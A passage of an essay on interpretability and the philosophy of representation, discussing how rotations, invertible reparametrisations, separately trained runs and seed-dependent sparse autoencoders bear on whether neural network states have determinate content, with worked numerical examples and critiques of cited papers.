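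But the premise is too strong, because when Sweeney translated the new lists back, all ten coordinates matched. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) separates two requirements that the premise conflates. A procedure for finding a direction should give Qp for the rotated network if it gives p for the original. A statement about the direction should then be true of both networks or false of both. "The plural direction is (1, 0)" fails this test because the direction rotates with the network, while "adding the plural direction favours a plural verb" passes because the direction's effect stays the same.

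If the sceptic's premise were true, the road map from the first section would represent nothing, because turning the map upside down changes the direction of every line.

Even a theory that ties content to geometry gives the sceptic no help here, since rotation preserves angles and distances.

### When angles depend on coordinates

Some transformations other than rotation also leave a transformer's predictions unchanged, but do change angles. The predictions depend on the model's final states only through dot products with the output vectors. If we multiply the final states by any invertible matrix A and the output vectors by its inverse transpose, every logit stays the same. For example, if A doubles the first coordinate of each state, the inverse transpose halves the first coordinate of each output vector.

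| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First state | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Second state | (0.6, 0.8) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| Output vector | (1, 2) | (0.5, 2) |
| Logit in the first state | 1 | 1 |
| Logit in the second state | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Cosine between the states | 0.60 | 0.83 |

In a transformer with gains, doubling one gain in the last normalisation step makes exactly this change. Folding the gains into the output vectors is the same kind of change, so two researchers could measure different angles in the same model because only one of them had folded them in.

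Yao and colleagues point out that attention has a similar freedom. Any invertible change to the queries leaves the attention scores the same if a matching change to the keys undoes it. This matters for KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosines between their keys. Because KeyDiff uses the keys without being adjusted for such a change, it could discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function.

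The same freedom can change the angle between a probe and a steering vector, which researchers often treat as the same vector. A probe reads a property from a state, while a steering vector adds the property to it. Suppose both are (1, 1). The steering vector transforms like a state, so the change in the table makes it (2, 1). The probe transforms like an output vector and becomes (0.5, 1), so the cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.8. A rotation would have kept them parallel.

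Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes they survive. Some of their results are:

| Claim | Rotations | Rotations and uniform scaling | All invertible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| These states span a 12-dimensional space | yes | yes | yes |
| Two subspaces share a direction | yes | yes | yes |
| The cosine between two directions is 0.6 | yes | yes | no |
| This state is the nearest neighbour of that one | yes | yes | no |
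| Two states are 5 units apart | yes | no | no |

Yao and colleagues accept that a stored model's angles are facts about it, since it has only one set of weights. But these facts concern those particular weights and the training that produced them. A more general conclusion requires showing that the angles are stable across training runs.

In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied simple recommendation systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. Training usually includes a penalty on large numbers. If that penalty depends only on the dot products, stretching a coordinate of the user vectors and shrinking the same coordinate of the item vectors by the same factor changes neither the predictions nor the penalty. In one case, a permitted rescaling made the cosine between every two different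 items exactly zero, as if no item resembled any other. Penalising the two sets of vectors separately ruled out such rescaling and left only rotations. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem, and that the freedom to rescale disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1. The two papers disagree less than this title suggests, since Steck and colleagues also say that cosine similarity itself isn't the underlying problem, and propose training with it as a remedy.

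For language models, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the freedom to choose A and look for an inner product with a better justification. They propose that concepts which can vary independently should be perpendicular. For example, a word can change from English to French without changing from male to female. They also assume that the language of a word picked at random from the vocabulary tells us little about its gender. These conditions rule out most inner products but leave one free number for each dimension. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers and set them all to 1, which gives

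⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v,

where u and v are differences between output vectors, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Unlike the ordinary dot product, this quantity doesn't depend on the coordinates. If A multiplies the output vectors, Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

(Au)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

Park and colleagues report evidence from the language model LLaMA-2 that this inner product reflects the meanings of words. A later paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), extends the approach to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same inner product to compare concepts across languages.

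A quantity can be independent of coordinates and still not be very informative. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, the perpendicular directions that Park and colleagues found appear almost everywhere, including where they shouldn't. A similar method that Cain describes for hidden states, which uses the average of hhᵀ in place of Σ, shows how this could happen. If the only data are two states that aren't parallel, such as those in the table above, the method makes them exactly perpendicular. The effect is weaker with thousands of states, but researchers who find that two concepts are perpendicular still need to show that unrelated directions are further from perpendicular.

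If a theory ties content to angles and measures them with the inner product based on Cain's average of hhᵀ, Cain's stretch of the network in the first section preserves every angle. The stretch therefore doesn't change what the states represent, although such a theory had seemed to imply that it could.

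## Different codes in separately trained networks

Training the same design twice from different random weights produces two separate networks, whereas rotating a residual stream produces another version of the same network. A steering vector made for one separately trained network usually fails in the other. A sceptic could conclude that the networks share no concepts, because neither has components that can use the other's states, or even that neither has determinate concepts. This argument is also a reconstruction, and the most detailed study of the mismatch concludes that the networks learn the same features. In the 1990s, philosophers debated a version of this problem for much smaller networks.

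### Concepts as positions in a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region in a space of activation states, and that two concepts are similar if their regions are close together. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, discuss his example of a space for faces. Each dimension stands for a property that affects how a face looks, such as nose width, and faces that look alike lie near each other. If the person's weight replaced nose width, faces that look alike would no longer reliably lie near each other, so whether closeness matches similarity depends on what the dimensions mean.

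Fodor and Lepore objected in 1992 that, on Churchland's theory, two people can have the same concept only if their spaces have the same dimensions. Churchland then has to explain what makes two dimensions the same in meaning, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve. Suppose one person thinks Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has a dimension the second's lacks, and the theory gives no way to compare their concepts of Nebraska. Since no two people share all their beliefs, the theory could make every concept private. Fodor and Lepore took this as a reason to reject the theory rather than to conclude that people share no concepts.

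### Laakso and Cottrell's reply

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, restated the objection for neural networks. If two networks have different weights and different numbers of neurons, how can anyone tell whether they represent their inputs in the same way? Their answer was to ignore the dimensions and compare distances. Here are the states that three colour samples might produce in two small networks:

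| Sample | Network with two hidden neurons | Network with three hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Yellow | (1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) |
| Blue | (1, 2) | (5, 4, −2) |
| Distance from red to yellow | 1 | 3 |
| Distance from yellow to blue | 2 | 6 |
| Distance from red to blue | 2.24 | 6.71 |

The coordinates have nothing in common, but every distance in the second network is three times the corresponding distance in the first, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly enlarging either space would not change this correlation.

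Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to classify 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple, using measurements of the light at different wavelengths. They encoded the samples in several ways, which they compared to the sensory systems of different species. One encoding used decimal fractions, another binary digits, and a third overlapping bumps of activity. A fourth gave the network only each sample's serial number, which carried some information because the samples were ordered by colour. They trained five networks, each with three hidden neurons, on each encoding.

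Networks trained on the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. Networks trained on different encodings among the first three had correlations above 0.8, but those encodings were already similar, which could account for some of the agreement. Distances between samples in the decimal and bump encodings were almost perfectly correlated, and distances in the binary encoding correlated at about 0.6 with both. The serial numbers were a harder test, and the correlations were lower.

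A second experiment varied the number of hidden neurons. Networks with one or two failed to learn. Those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.934 with one another, for both the decimal encoding and a version of the serial numbers. They had not simply copied the geometry of their inputs, since the correlations between hidden states and inputs averaged only 0.23 and 0.33. This is good evidence that networks of different sizes can arrive at the same arrangement. The correlation between the two encodings was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

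Some of the agreement must come from the task. Any two networks that group the samples into the same five tight clusters will have short distances within clusters and long ones between them. The high correlations therefore show that the networks grouped the samples in the same way, but they may not show much more.

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, but their objection was about dimensions with meanings. Suppose two people agree about how hard, heavy and dark rocks are, but one also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts of a rock match on three dimensions, yet it seems wrong to call the concepts the same. A brain state's position in neural space doesn't determine its function either. A pattern in a small group of neurons might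 make an animal flee, but the same pattern might not if those neurons were connected to a larger brain.

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, damaged a language model and then trained it until its internal states again had almost the same geometry as the original's. The two models' similarity was about 0.99 on CKA, a score that ignores rotation and uniform scaling, but the retrained model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was still between 100 and 10,000 times the original's. Training it to match the original's outputs instead brought its perplexity to within about 1 per cent of the original's, although the internal geometry was no closer than before. Han writes of features that "the coordinates have no meaning", but concludes only that a model's capability depends on its output function. That conclusion is compatible with the model's internal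 states having content.

Fodor and Lepore are right, then, that matching distances don't guarantee matching content. Harding's second condition, that the network must use the information, requires evidence about the readers too. Researchers have since devised many measures of similarity, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* describes what makes two neural systems alike as an open question. But Laakso and Cottrell answered the narrower question about networks by showing that they can be compared even when their neurons differ in number or wiring.

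### One rotation between nine runs

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a language model with six layers and a residual stream of 512 coordinates. The runs had the same design but different random seeds, which determine the starting weights. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the first run. Its encoder uses one list of weights per feature to measure how active that feature is in a state. Its decoder has one direction per feature and rebuilds the state by adding these directions, each scaled by its feature's activity.

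The measure of success was explained variance:

1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the mean state).

When McCann applied the first run's autoencoder to the other runs, the average reconstruction score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the place in the network, and was negative from the third layer onwards. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and guessing the mean scores 0, so a score of −2.11 means the squared error is more than three times that of guessing the mean.

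McCann then looked for a rotation that would carry one run's states onto the other's. The method, called orthogonal Procrustes, works as follows:

1. Run both networks on the same text, and pair the states that they produce for each token.
2. Subtract each network's mean state.
3. Find the rotation R, possibly combined with a reflection, that makes the total squared distance between the paired states as small as possible.

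If p and q are a pair of states, the squared distance after rotation is

‖Rp − q‖² = ‖p‖² + ‖q‖² − 2(Rp)·q.

Rotation doesn't change lengths, so only the last term depends on R. The best rotation therefore maximises the sum of the dot products (Rp)·q. Suppose two tokens give the states (3, 0) and (0, 1) in one run, and (0, 3) and (−1, 0) in the other. The dot products sum to 0 without rotation and to 10 after a turn of 90 degrees. This is the maximum, because each rotated state then coincides with its partner. In 512 dimensions, the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives the best rotation directly.

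After this rotation, the first run's autoencoder scored between 0.85 and 0.99 on the other runs. McCann found the same pattern in a much smaller transformer trained to check brackets, where rotation raised negative scores to at least 0.965. The title of *Polymorphism Is Rotation* refers to networks with the "same function" but "mutually unintelligible interior coordinates". McCann concludes that two runs have learned the same features if a rotation matches them, although a sceptic could start from the same description.

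### How much the rotation explains

One control in McCann's study makes the recovery less impressive. On the bracket task, the autoencoder scored between 0.94 and 0.98 when reconstructing random noise with the same mean and covariance as real states, and between 0.976 and 0.990 on rotated states from other runs. McCann includes the noise to show how poorly unrotated states score, but it also shows that an input can score well without containing any of the features the autoencoder learned. A high score after rotation could therefore mean only that the two sets of states have the same overall shape.

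A better test is whether individual features become active on the same tokens. McCann applied the first run's autoencoder to two runs of Pythia and correlated each feature's activity in one with its activity in the other. Without rotation, the average correlation was below 0.08 everywhere in the network. With rotation, it was between 0.25 and 0.44, and 15 to 51 per cent of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the place in the network. The rotation recovers something the runs have in common, but a large share of the features still behave differently.

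There is less evidence about what the features do. McCann built three steering vectors on the first run, for sentiment, names and large numbers, and added them unrotated to other runs. They changed the other runs' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the first run's. McCann calls these effects inverted, but the measure used, KL divergence, shows only how much the predictions changed, not in which direction. *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, predicts that rotating the vectors first would improve the results.

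Two separately trained networks also differ more than a network and its rotated copy do. McCann searched for reorderings, rescalings and rotations that would turn one bracket-checking network's weights into those of another run, but the largest remaining error was still more than 260 times the limit set in advance. The compensation rule alone therefore can't explain why the states of separate runs match.

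McCann also claims that the rotations between runs are uniformly random, mainly because they are as far from leaving everything in place as a random rotation would be, and because the angles by which they turn different planes are spread evenly round the circle. But some very orderly transformations pass both tests. Moving each of the 512 coordinates along by one place, with the last going to the front, gives exactly the expected distance of 32 and perfectly even angles. McCann rules out a simple reordering of the model's own coordinates, but the same shift along some other fixed set of axes would pass every test. The data do establish that the rotations are large.

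### A puzzle about the decoders

Another of McCann's results seems to conflict with the rotation. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each run and, without applying any rotation, looked for pairs of features with similar decoder directions. In the middle layers of Pythia, at least 99 per cent of features had a partner in the other run with a cosine above 0.5, and the average cosine with the best partner was 0.91 to 0.93.

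If the runs' features correspond through a large rotation, these cosines should be close to zero. The average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is the trace of R (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by the number of dimensions d. McCann reports the distance between R and the identity matrix I, and the two quantities are related by

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R).

With d = 512 and an average distance of 31.99, the average cosine is 0.0006. A feature could by chance be closer than average to one of the other autoencoder's 4,096 directions, but if the directions were random, the closest would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16 with it.

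McCann's explanation, that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame, can't be right as it stands. An autoencoder rebuilds the same state that it reads, so if one run's states are rotated relative to another's, its decoder directions must be rotated too. McCann also calls a high decoder cosine necessary for two networks to share features. An exactly rotated copy of a network is a counterexample, since it has all the original's features but its decoder directions are nearly perpendicular to the original's.

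The cosines are suspiciously high. EleutherAI found that only 53 per cent of features matched between two autoencoders trained on the same layer of a single Pythia model, although its test for a match was stricter.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests a different explanation. It describes an autoencoder whose decoder directions had mostly stayed close to their random starting points even when its performance had nearly levelled off. If McCann's autoencoders all began from the same random directions, their decoders could match without having learned anything in common. For example, two directions that each keep a cosine of 0.96 with a shared starting point, and otherwise drift independently, have a cosine of about 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.92 with each other, which is the value McCann found. Retraining the autoencoders from different starting points would test this explanation. Either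 way, the fitted rotation doesn't depend on the decoders, because McCann computed it from the networks' own states.

### Why separate runs line up

For the last layer of a language model, there is a proof that two runs with identical predictions must be related by a linear map. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, attribute the result to Roeder and colleagues. The main idea is short. Let h(x) and k(x) be the final states of two runs on the input x, and let u and v be their output vectors for each token. If the runs assign the same probabilities to every token, the gap between any two tokens' logits must also be the same in both:

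(u₁ − u₀)·h(x) = (v₁ − v₀)·k(x).

There is one such equation for each token compared with token 0. Collecting d of them gives Mh(x) = Nk(x), where the rows of M and N are the differences between output vectors. If both matrices are invertible, then

h(x) = M⁻¹N k(x) for every x.

The previous section showed that multiplying the final states by an invertible matrix can leave every prediction unchanged. Conversely, this result shows that if two runs make the same predictions, their final states can differ only by such a matrix. According to Nelson and colleagues, later work by Marconato and colleagues extends this result to networks with different numbers of dimensions, which are related by a linear map on part of the space.

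Nelson and colleagues prove a similar result for earlier layers. Suppose two networks give the same outputs, and their later layers hardly change the distances between states. The distances between states in each network are then close to the distances between outputs, and therefore close to the distances in the other network. Two sets of points with the same distances can differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift. The guarantee weakens quickly as the later layers change distances more. If they can stretch or shrink distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the permitted error is proportional to √(2L + L²), which is 0.14 when L is 0.01 and 0.46 when L is 0.1.

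They also measured how well pairs of real networks line up. The table gives the average error left after applying the best map of each kind, as a fraction of the diameter of the space the states occupy.

| Map between the two runs | Pythia-160M (language) | ResNet-18 (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the coordinates | 0.219 | 0.382 |
| Independent component analysis | 0.202 | 0.312 |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.150 | 0.206 |
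| Any linear map | 0.131 | 0.175 |

Independent component analysis finds axes for each network using only that network's own states, so it needs no matched pairs of states. It achieved 25 per cent of the improvement that a fitted rotation made for Pythia, and 40 per cent for ResNet-18. Yuan and Søgaard's alignment of Othello models, which also used no matched pairs, is further evidence that some of the shared structure can be found without them. McCann cites work from 2025 in which Alan Chen and colleagues related language models of different sizes by learning affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) between their residual streams. The maps transferred sparse autoencoders well enough to save much of the computation needed to train new ones.

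### When no simple map is enough

The same table shows that even the best linear map leaves an error of 13 per cent for Pythia and 17.5 per cent for ResNet-18. Real networks are trained imperfectly on finite data, so their predictions differ, and networks whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different states. Nelson and colleagues cite a proof by Nielsen and colleagues that two language models can be very close in KL divergence without having similar final states.

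Suppose, for example, that there are only two possible tokens. If one run gives the right token a probability of 0.9999 and another gives it 0.99999999, the KL divergence is below 0.001, but the gap between the two logits is 9.2 in the first run and 18.4 in the second. A linear map could correct for this if the second run doubled the gap for every sentence, but if it doubles the gap for only some sentences, no linear map will fit them all.

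A poor fit has several possible causes. One network might represent a property along a line and the other along a curve, or one might represent something that the other doesn't represent at all. The average error doesn't show which is the case. To find out whether the second network lacks a concept, researchers have to look for it there, with probes and interventions designed for that network's states.

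### Same content, different code

The sceptic's first conclusion follows only if the same content requires the same code, so that one network's readers could use the other's states without translation. This premise has some plausibility. A state affects its network only through that network's readers, and they cannot use another network's states. If an outsider has to supply a translation, the outsider may have supplied the shared content too, since a sufficiently flexible translation might match almost any two networks.

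A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers, while the states of 65,536 tokens, the amount of text McCann used for Pythia, contain more than 33 million numbers. A rotation is therefore not flexible enough to line up most pairs of unrelated clouds of states. Laakso and Cottrell compare distances, which requires no translation.

The premise also fails when nobody translates one code into another. Suppose one network represents a plural noun as (2, 0) and reads it with the weights (1, 0), while another represents it as (0, 2) and reads it with (0, 1). Each reader outputs 2 for its own network's state, producing a plural verb, but outputs 0 for the other network's state. Both networks can still meet Harding's conditions for representing plurality, because those conditions concern each network's own inputs, readers and errors. They don't require one network to read the other, just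 as two people can both understand the number seven without sharing a language.

The premise that a changed code means changed concepts would have a strange consequence for a single network as well. The network could lose a concept it was using successfully merely because its states and readers had rotated together during training. McCann compared an early stage of one Pythia run with its final stage and found that an autoencoder trained on one scored −0.86 on the other, and 0.73 after a rotation. McCann treats this result cautiously, since it comes from one layer of one run.

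The sceptic's second conclusion, that neither network has determinate concepts, requires the additional premise that a network's concepts are determinate only if another network shares them. This premise is hard to defend, because deleting every other copy of a model doesn't change what the remaining one does with plural nouns.

Nor, on a causal theory, does having the same code guarantee having the same content, as the example of the two Othello clubs showed.

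### What an alignment leaves open

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two ways a network's representations can be stable. They can be consistent from one training run to the next, and they can also match the hidden factors that generated the data. This second property is stronger, and proving it takes extra assumptions. For one kind of network, they assume that the factors are independent, that generating data from them barely distorts distances, and that the network reconstructs its input perfectly.

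Every alignment described above is evidence of the first kind. It shows that two networks share a structure, which may fit more than one target. Even if a rotation perfectly aligned two networks trained on random Othello games, it would not determine which of the four possible physical squares "d3" refers to.

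## Sparse autoencoders that find different features

McCann's autoencoders covered nine different networks. Researchers have also trained many sparse autoencoders on a single network, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed, and got different lists of features. The researchers who measured these differences drew a conclusion about autoencoders. A sceptic could instead infer that the network has no determinate concepts, because equally careful analyses of the same states find different ones.

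### How training can end in different places

If feature i has the direction dᵢ and the activity fᵢ, which is never negative, a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a state x (apart from a constant vector) as

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

In the simplest design, training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second pushes most activities to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Every direction has length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activities. The seed determines the starting weights, and each training step adjusts them slightly to reduce the total.

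A hypothetical example shows why the starting point matters. A network forecasts waves in a harbour and stores the wind's velocity as two coordinates, its eastward and northward speeds. The data contain eight winds of 5 metres per second, the four in the table and their opposites. One dictionary has four features that point east, north, west and south. A second dictionary has the same four features rotated by about 37 degrees, so "tilted east" is (0.8, 0.6) and "tilted north" is (−0.6, 0.8).

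| Wind | Compass features | Sum | Tilted features | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | east 5 | 5 | tilted east 4, tilted south 3 | 7 |
| (4, 3) | east 4, north 3 | 7 | tilted east 5 | 5 |
| (0, 5) | north 5 | 5 | tilted east 3, tilted north 4 | 7 |
| (−3, 4) | west 3, north 4 | 7 | tilted north 5 | 5 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every wind exactly, and in each the activities sum to 48 over all eight winds. Turning the compass dictionary halfway towards the tilted one raises the sum to 50.6. A training run that starts near one dictionary would therefore have to pass through a higher loss to reach the other.

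### Thirty per cent in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the disagreement between real runs to the same cause, a loss with many separate low points. In their largest comparison, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each, trained on the smaller model Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35 per cent of a typical one's features appeared in none of the other eight.

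The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose first paired each feature with a partner in the other run, choosing the pairing that maximized the average cosine. They did this separately for the encoder's weights and the decoder's directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. This test is fairly lenient. The compass and tilted dictionaries would share all their features, since each direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its tilted counterpart.

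Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description predicted with 86.5 per cent accuracy whether a passage activated the feature. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

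The size of the disagreement depends on how the autoencoder limits its activities. The design described above uses ReLU to keep activities from going negative and a penalty to keep them small. Instead of using a penalty, a TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest activities for each state and sets the rest to zero. Paulo and Belrose found that TopK runs agreed less than ReLU runs, even with similar numbers of active features. In the conference version, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that the sudden jumps TopK introduces may make the disagreement worse.

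Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each feature reappeared when they changed the seed. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. These are some of their results for dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2:

| Type of autoencoder | Active features per state | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
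|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most repeatable design also rebuilds the states least accurately, so repeatability alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. More training helped, but about 8 per cent of the TopK features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

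A shared seed can also make autoencoders' features match more often than they would with different seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They suspect that this explains why another group was able to match features between neighbouring layers.

Some researchers hoped that autoencoders would list every feature in a model, which might let them verify that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features the model uses. Their conclusion is about what autoencoders produce, and they don't say that the model's states lack content.

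### Larger dictionaries, different parts

The features also change with the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

In a test of completeness, features from a larger autoencoder were added to a smaller one, one at a time. Some additions made the reconstructions worse, because the smaller autoencoder already covered the same information. Others improved them, which means the smaller autoencoder had missed some information.

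"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many features of large dictionaries split this way, often into parts that resembled the features of smaller dictionaries.

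Leask and colleagues illustrate one reason sparse autoencoders of different sizes find different features, using a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so each object activates one feature instead of two. If "blue" is (1, 0) and "square" is (0, 1), a blue square is (1, 1). The small dictionary reconstructs it with a total activity of 2, while a single feature in the direction of (1, 1) needs only 1.41. Because training penalises activity, the larger dictionary has a lower loss even if the network stores colour and shape separately.

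Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several sizes of dictionary and choosing the one that suits the task.

### What the runs share

Many of the features that differ between runs matter little to the model's predictions. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. They then compared removing some stable features with removing four times as many unstable ones, because stable features were active about 2.4 times as often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable features more often tracked surface details. Their automatic descriptions included "substring" 38.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

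The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. The main directions of that subspace in one run also accounted well for the unstable features of other runs. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the runs often produce different axes for the same subspace, as with the two dictionaries for the wind. This subspace is much larger than a plane, though. By their measure, it has about 60 per cent as many dimensions as the whole space, so substantial overlap is unsurprising.

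Gerasimov and colleagues tested the explanation on artificial data with 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space. Twenty of the directions lay in a single plane, and each state was the sum of eight of the 100 directions. Features for the 80 directions outside the plane reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce unstable features, but the researchers don't claim that it produces all the unstable features in real models.

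Even matching features can have different effects when removed. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two vision encoders, networks that turn images into vectors. Li removed a feature from a layer, ran the later layers and recorded how the output changed, then did the same with the matching feature from another training run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change (25 per cent in squared terms).

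The share of matched pairs that passed was 12, 41 and 70 per cent in three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size. When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. Only pairs with cosines above 0.7 for both encoder and decoder passed, but many of those failed, including 208 of 512 in the combination with the lowest pass rate. Li also tried to reproduce a removal with a weighted sum of all the features from the other run. In each combination, this worked for at most 11 of the features without a close match.

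The wind example shows that a second run can contain the information in the first run's feature and still produce a result like Li's. Removing "east" from the wind (4, 3) leaves (0, 3), while removing "tilted east" leaves nothing. Over all eight winds, the squared difference between the two removals is 72 per cent of the squared size of the first. The best weighted sum of the tilted features still leaves 46 per cent, well above Li's limit, although both dictionaries rebuild every wind perfectly. The weighted sum fails because "east" and "tilted east" are active for different winds, and no fixed weights can correct for that.

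### When only one dictionary fits

Sometimes the data do determine a single dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, derive a classic result of this kind, which applies under four conditions:

1. Each state is exactly a sum of feature directions, scaled by the features' activities.
2. No state uses more than s features.
3. Any 2s of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
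4. Every group of s features occurs together, with activities that vary freely.

With unlimited data, any two dictionaries that meet these conditions and fit the same states have the same features, apart from their order and scale.

The third condition ensures that each state has only one description. If two different sets of activities gave the same state, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2s directions that equals zero, which is impossible if those directions are independent. The full proof must also show that no rival dictionary fits. Squires and Ravikumar show this by examining which groups of s features span the same subspaces.

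Winds such as (4, 3) use two compass features, so s is 2, and the condition requires any four directions to be independent. The compass features fail it because a plane has at most two independent directions. The twenty directions that Gerasimov and colleagues placed in a plane fail for the same reason. GPT-2's 768 dimensions easily fit 128 independent directions, so having 64 active features per state doesn't in itself break the condition. But a real dictionary can break it if groups of closely related features are crowded into a few dimensions. The TopK autoencoder in the table above also left about 11 per cent of the variance unexplained, so the states are not exact sums of its features. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the assumptions behind ordinary sparse autoencoders omit the third condition and so don't carry the same guarantee.

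Independent component analysis can recover features without assuming sparsity if the features vary independently, are no more numerous than the dimensions, and include at most one that is normally distributed. The last condition is needed because two independent normal variables with the same variance form a round cloud, which looks the same however the axes are rotated.

A unique set of features is useful only if training finds it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that one training method recovers every true feature when the data follow the paper's statistical model, in which each state is a sparse sum of features with non-negative activities. The method adjusts each feature's threshold to control how often the feature is active. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a practical version of the method gave more consistent features across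 runs than TopK did.

When the conditions hold, the data determine which dictionary is correct, even if a single run doesn't find it, so two runs that disagree can't both be right. Several dictionaries may fit the data equally well when the conditions fail, as they do for the wind.

### One network, two lists of parts

Rotating a residual stream changes every state and every component that reads it, but training a second autoencoder from a different seed leaves the network unchanged, because the autoencoder is a separate program that an analyst applies to stored states. Seed dependence is therefore not a symmetry of the network. In this case, the T in the general form of the sceptic's argument changes only which vehicles the analyst picks out.

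Suppose a later part of the harbour network predicts wave height using the weights (2, 1). Its output for the wind (4, 3) is 4×2 + 3×1 = 11. In the compass dictionary, "east" contributes 8 and "north" contributes 3. In the tilted dictionary, "tilted east" contributes all 11, since its activity is 5 and each unit of activity adds 2.2. The analyst counts two active features with the first dictionary and one with the second, but the wind and the forecast are the same.

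Harding's conditions don't depend on the choice of dictionary either. The state carries information about the wind, the network uses it to predict waves, and a faulty sensor could make the state wrong. Some questions about causes also have definite answers. We can test whether the wind's eastward speed affected the forecast by asking what the network would predict for a wind with the same northward speed and no eastward speed. The state for that wind is (0, 3) and the output is 3, whichever dictionary the analyst uses.

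Even when two autoencoders tie, some fact about the network could still favour one dictionary over the other. The loss depends only on the reconstruction error and the size of the activities, not on what later layers do with the states. If one later neuron read only the eastward speed and another only the northward speed, and each applied ReLU to the result, the network would treat the compass directions separately. This would be a reason to prefer the compass dictionary, although the two losses would still be equal.

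### Must each content have its own carrier?

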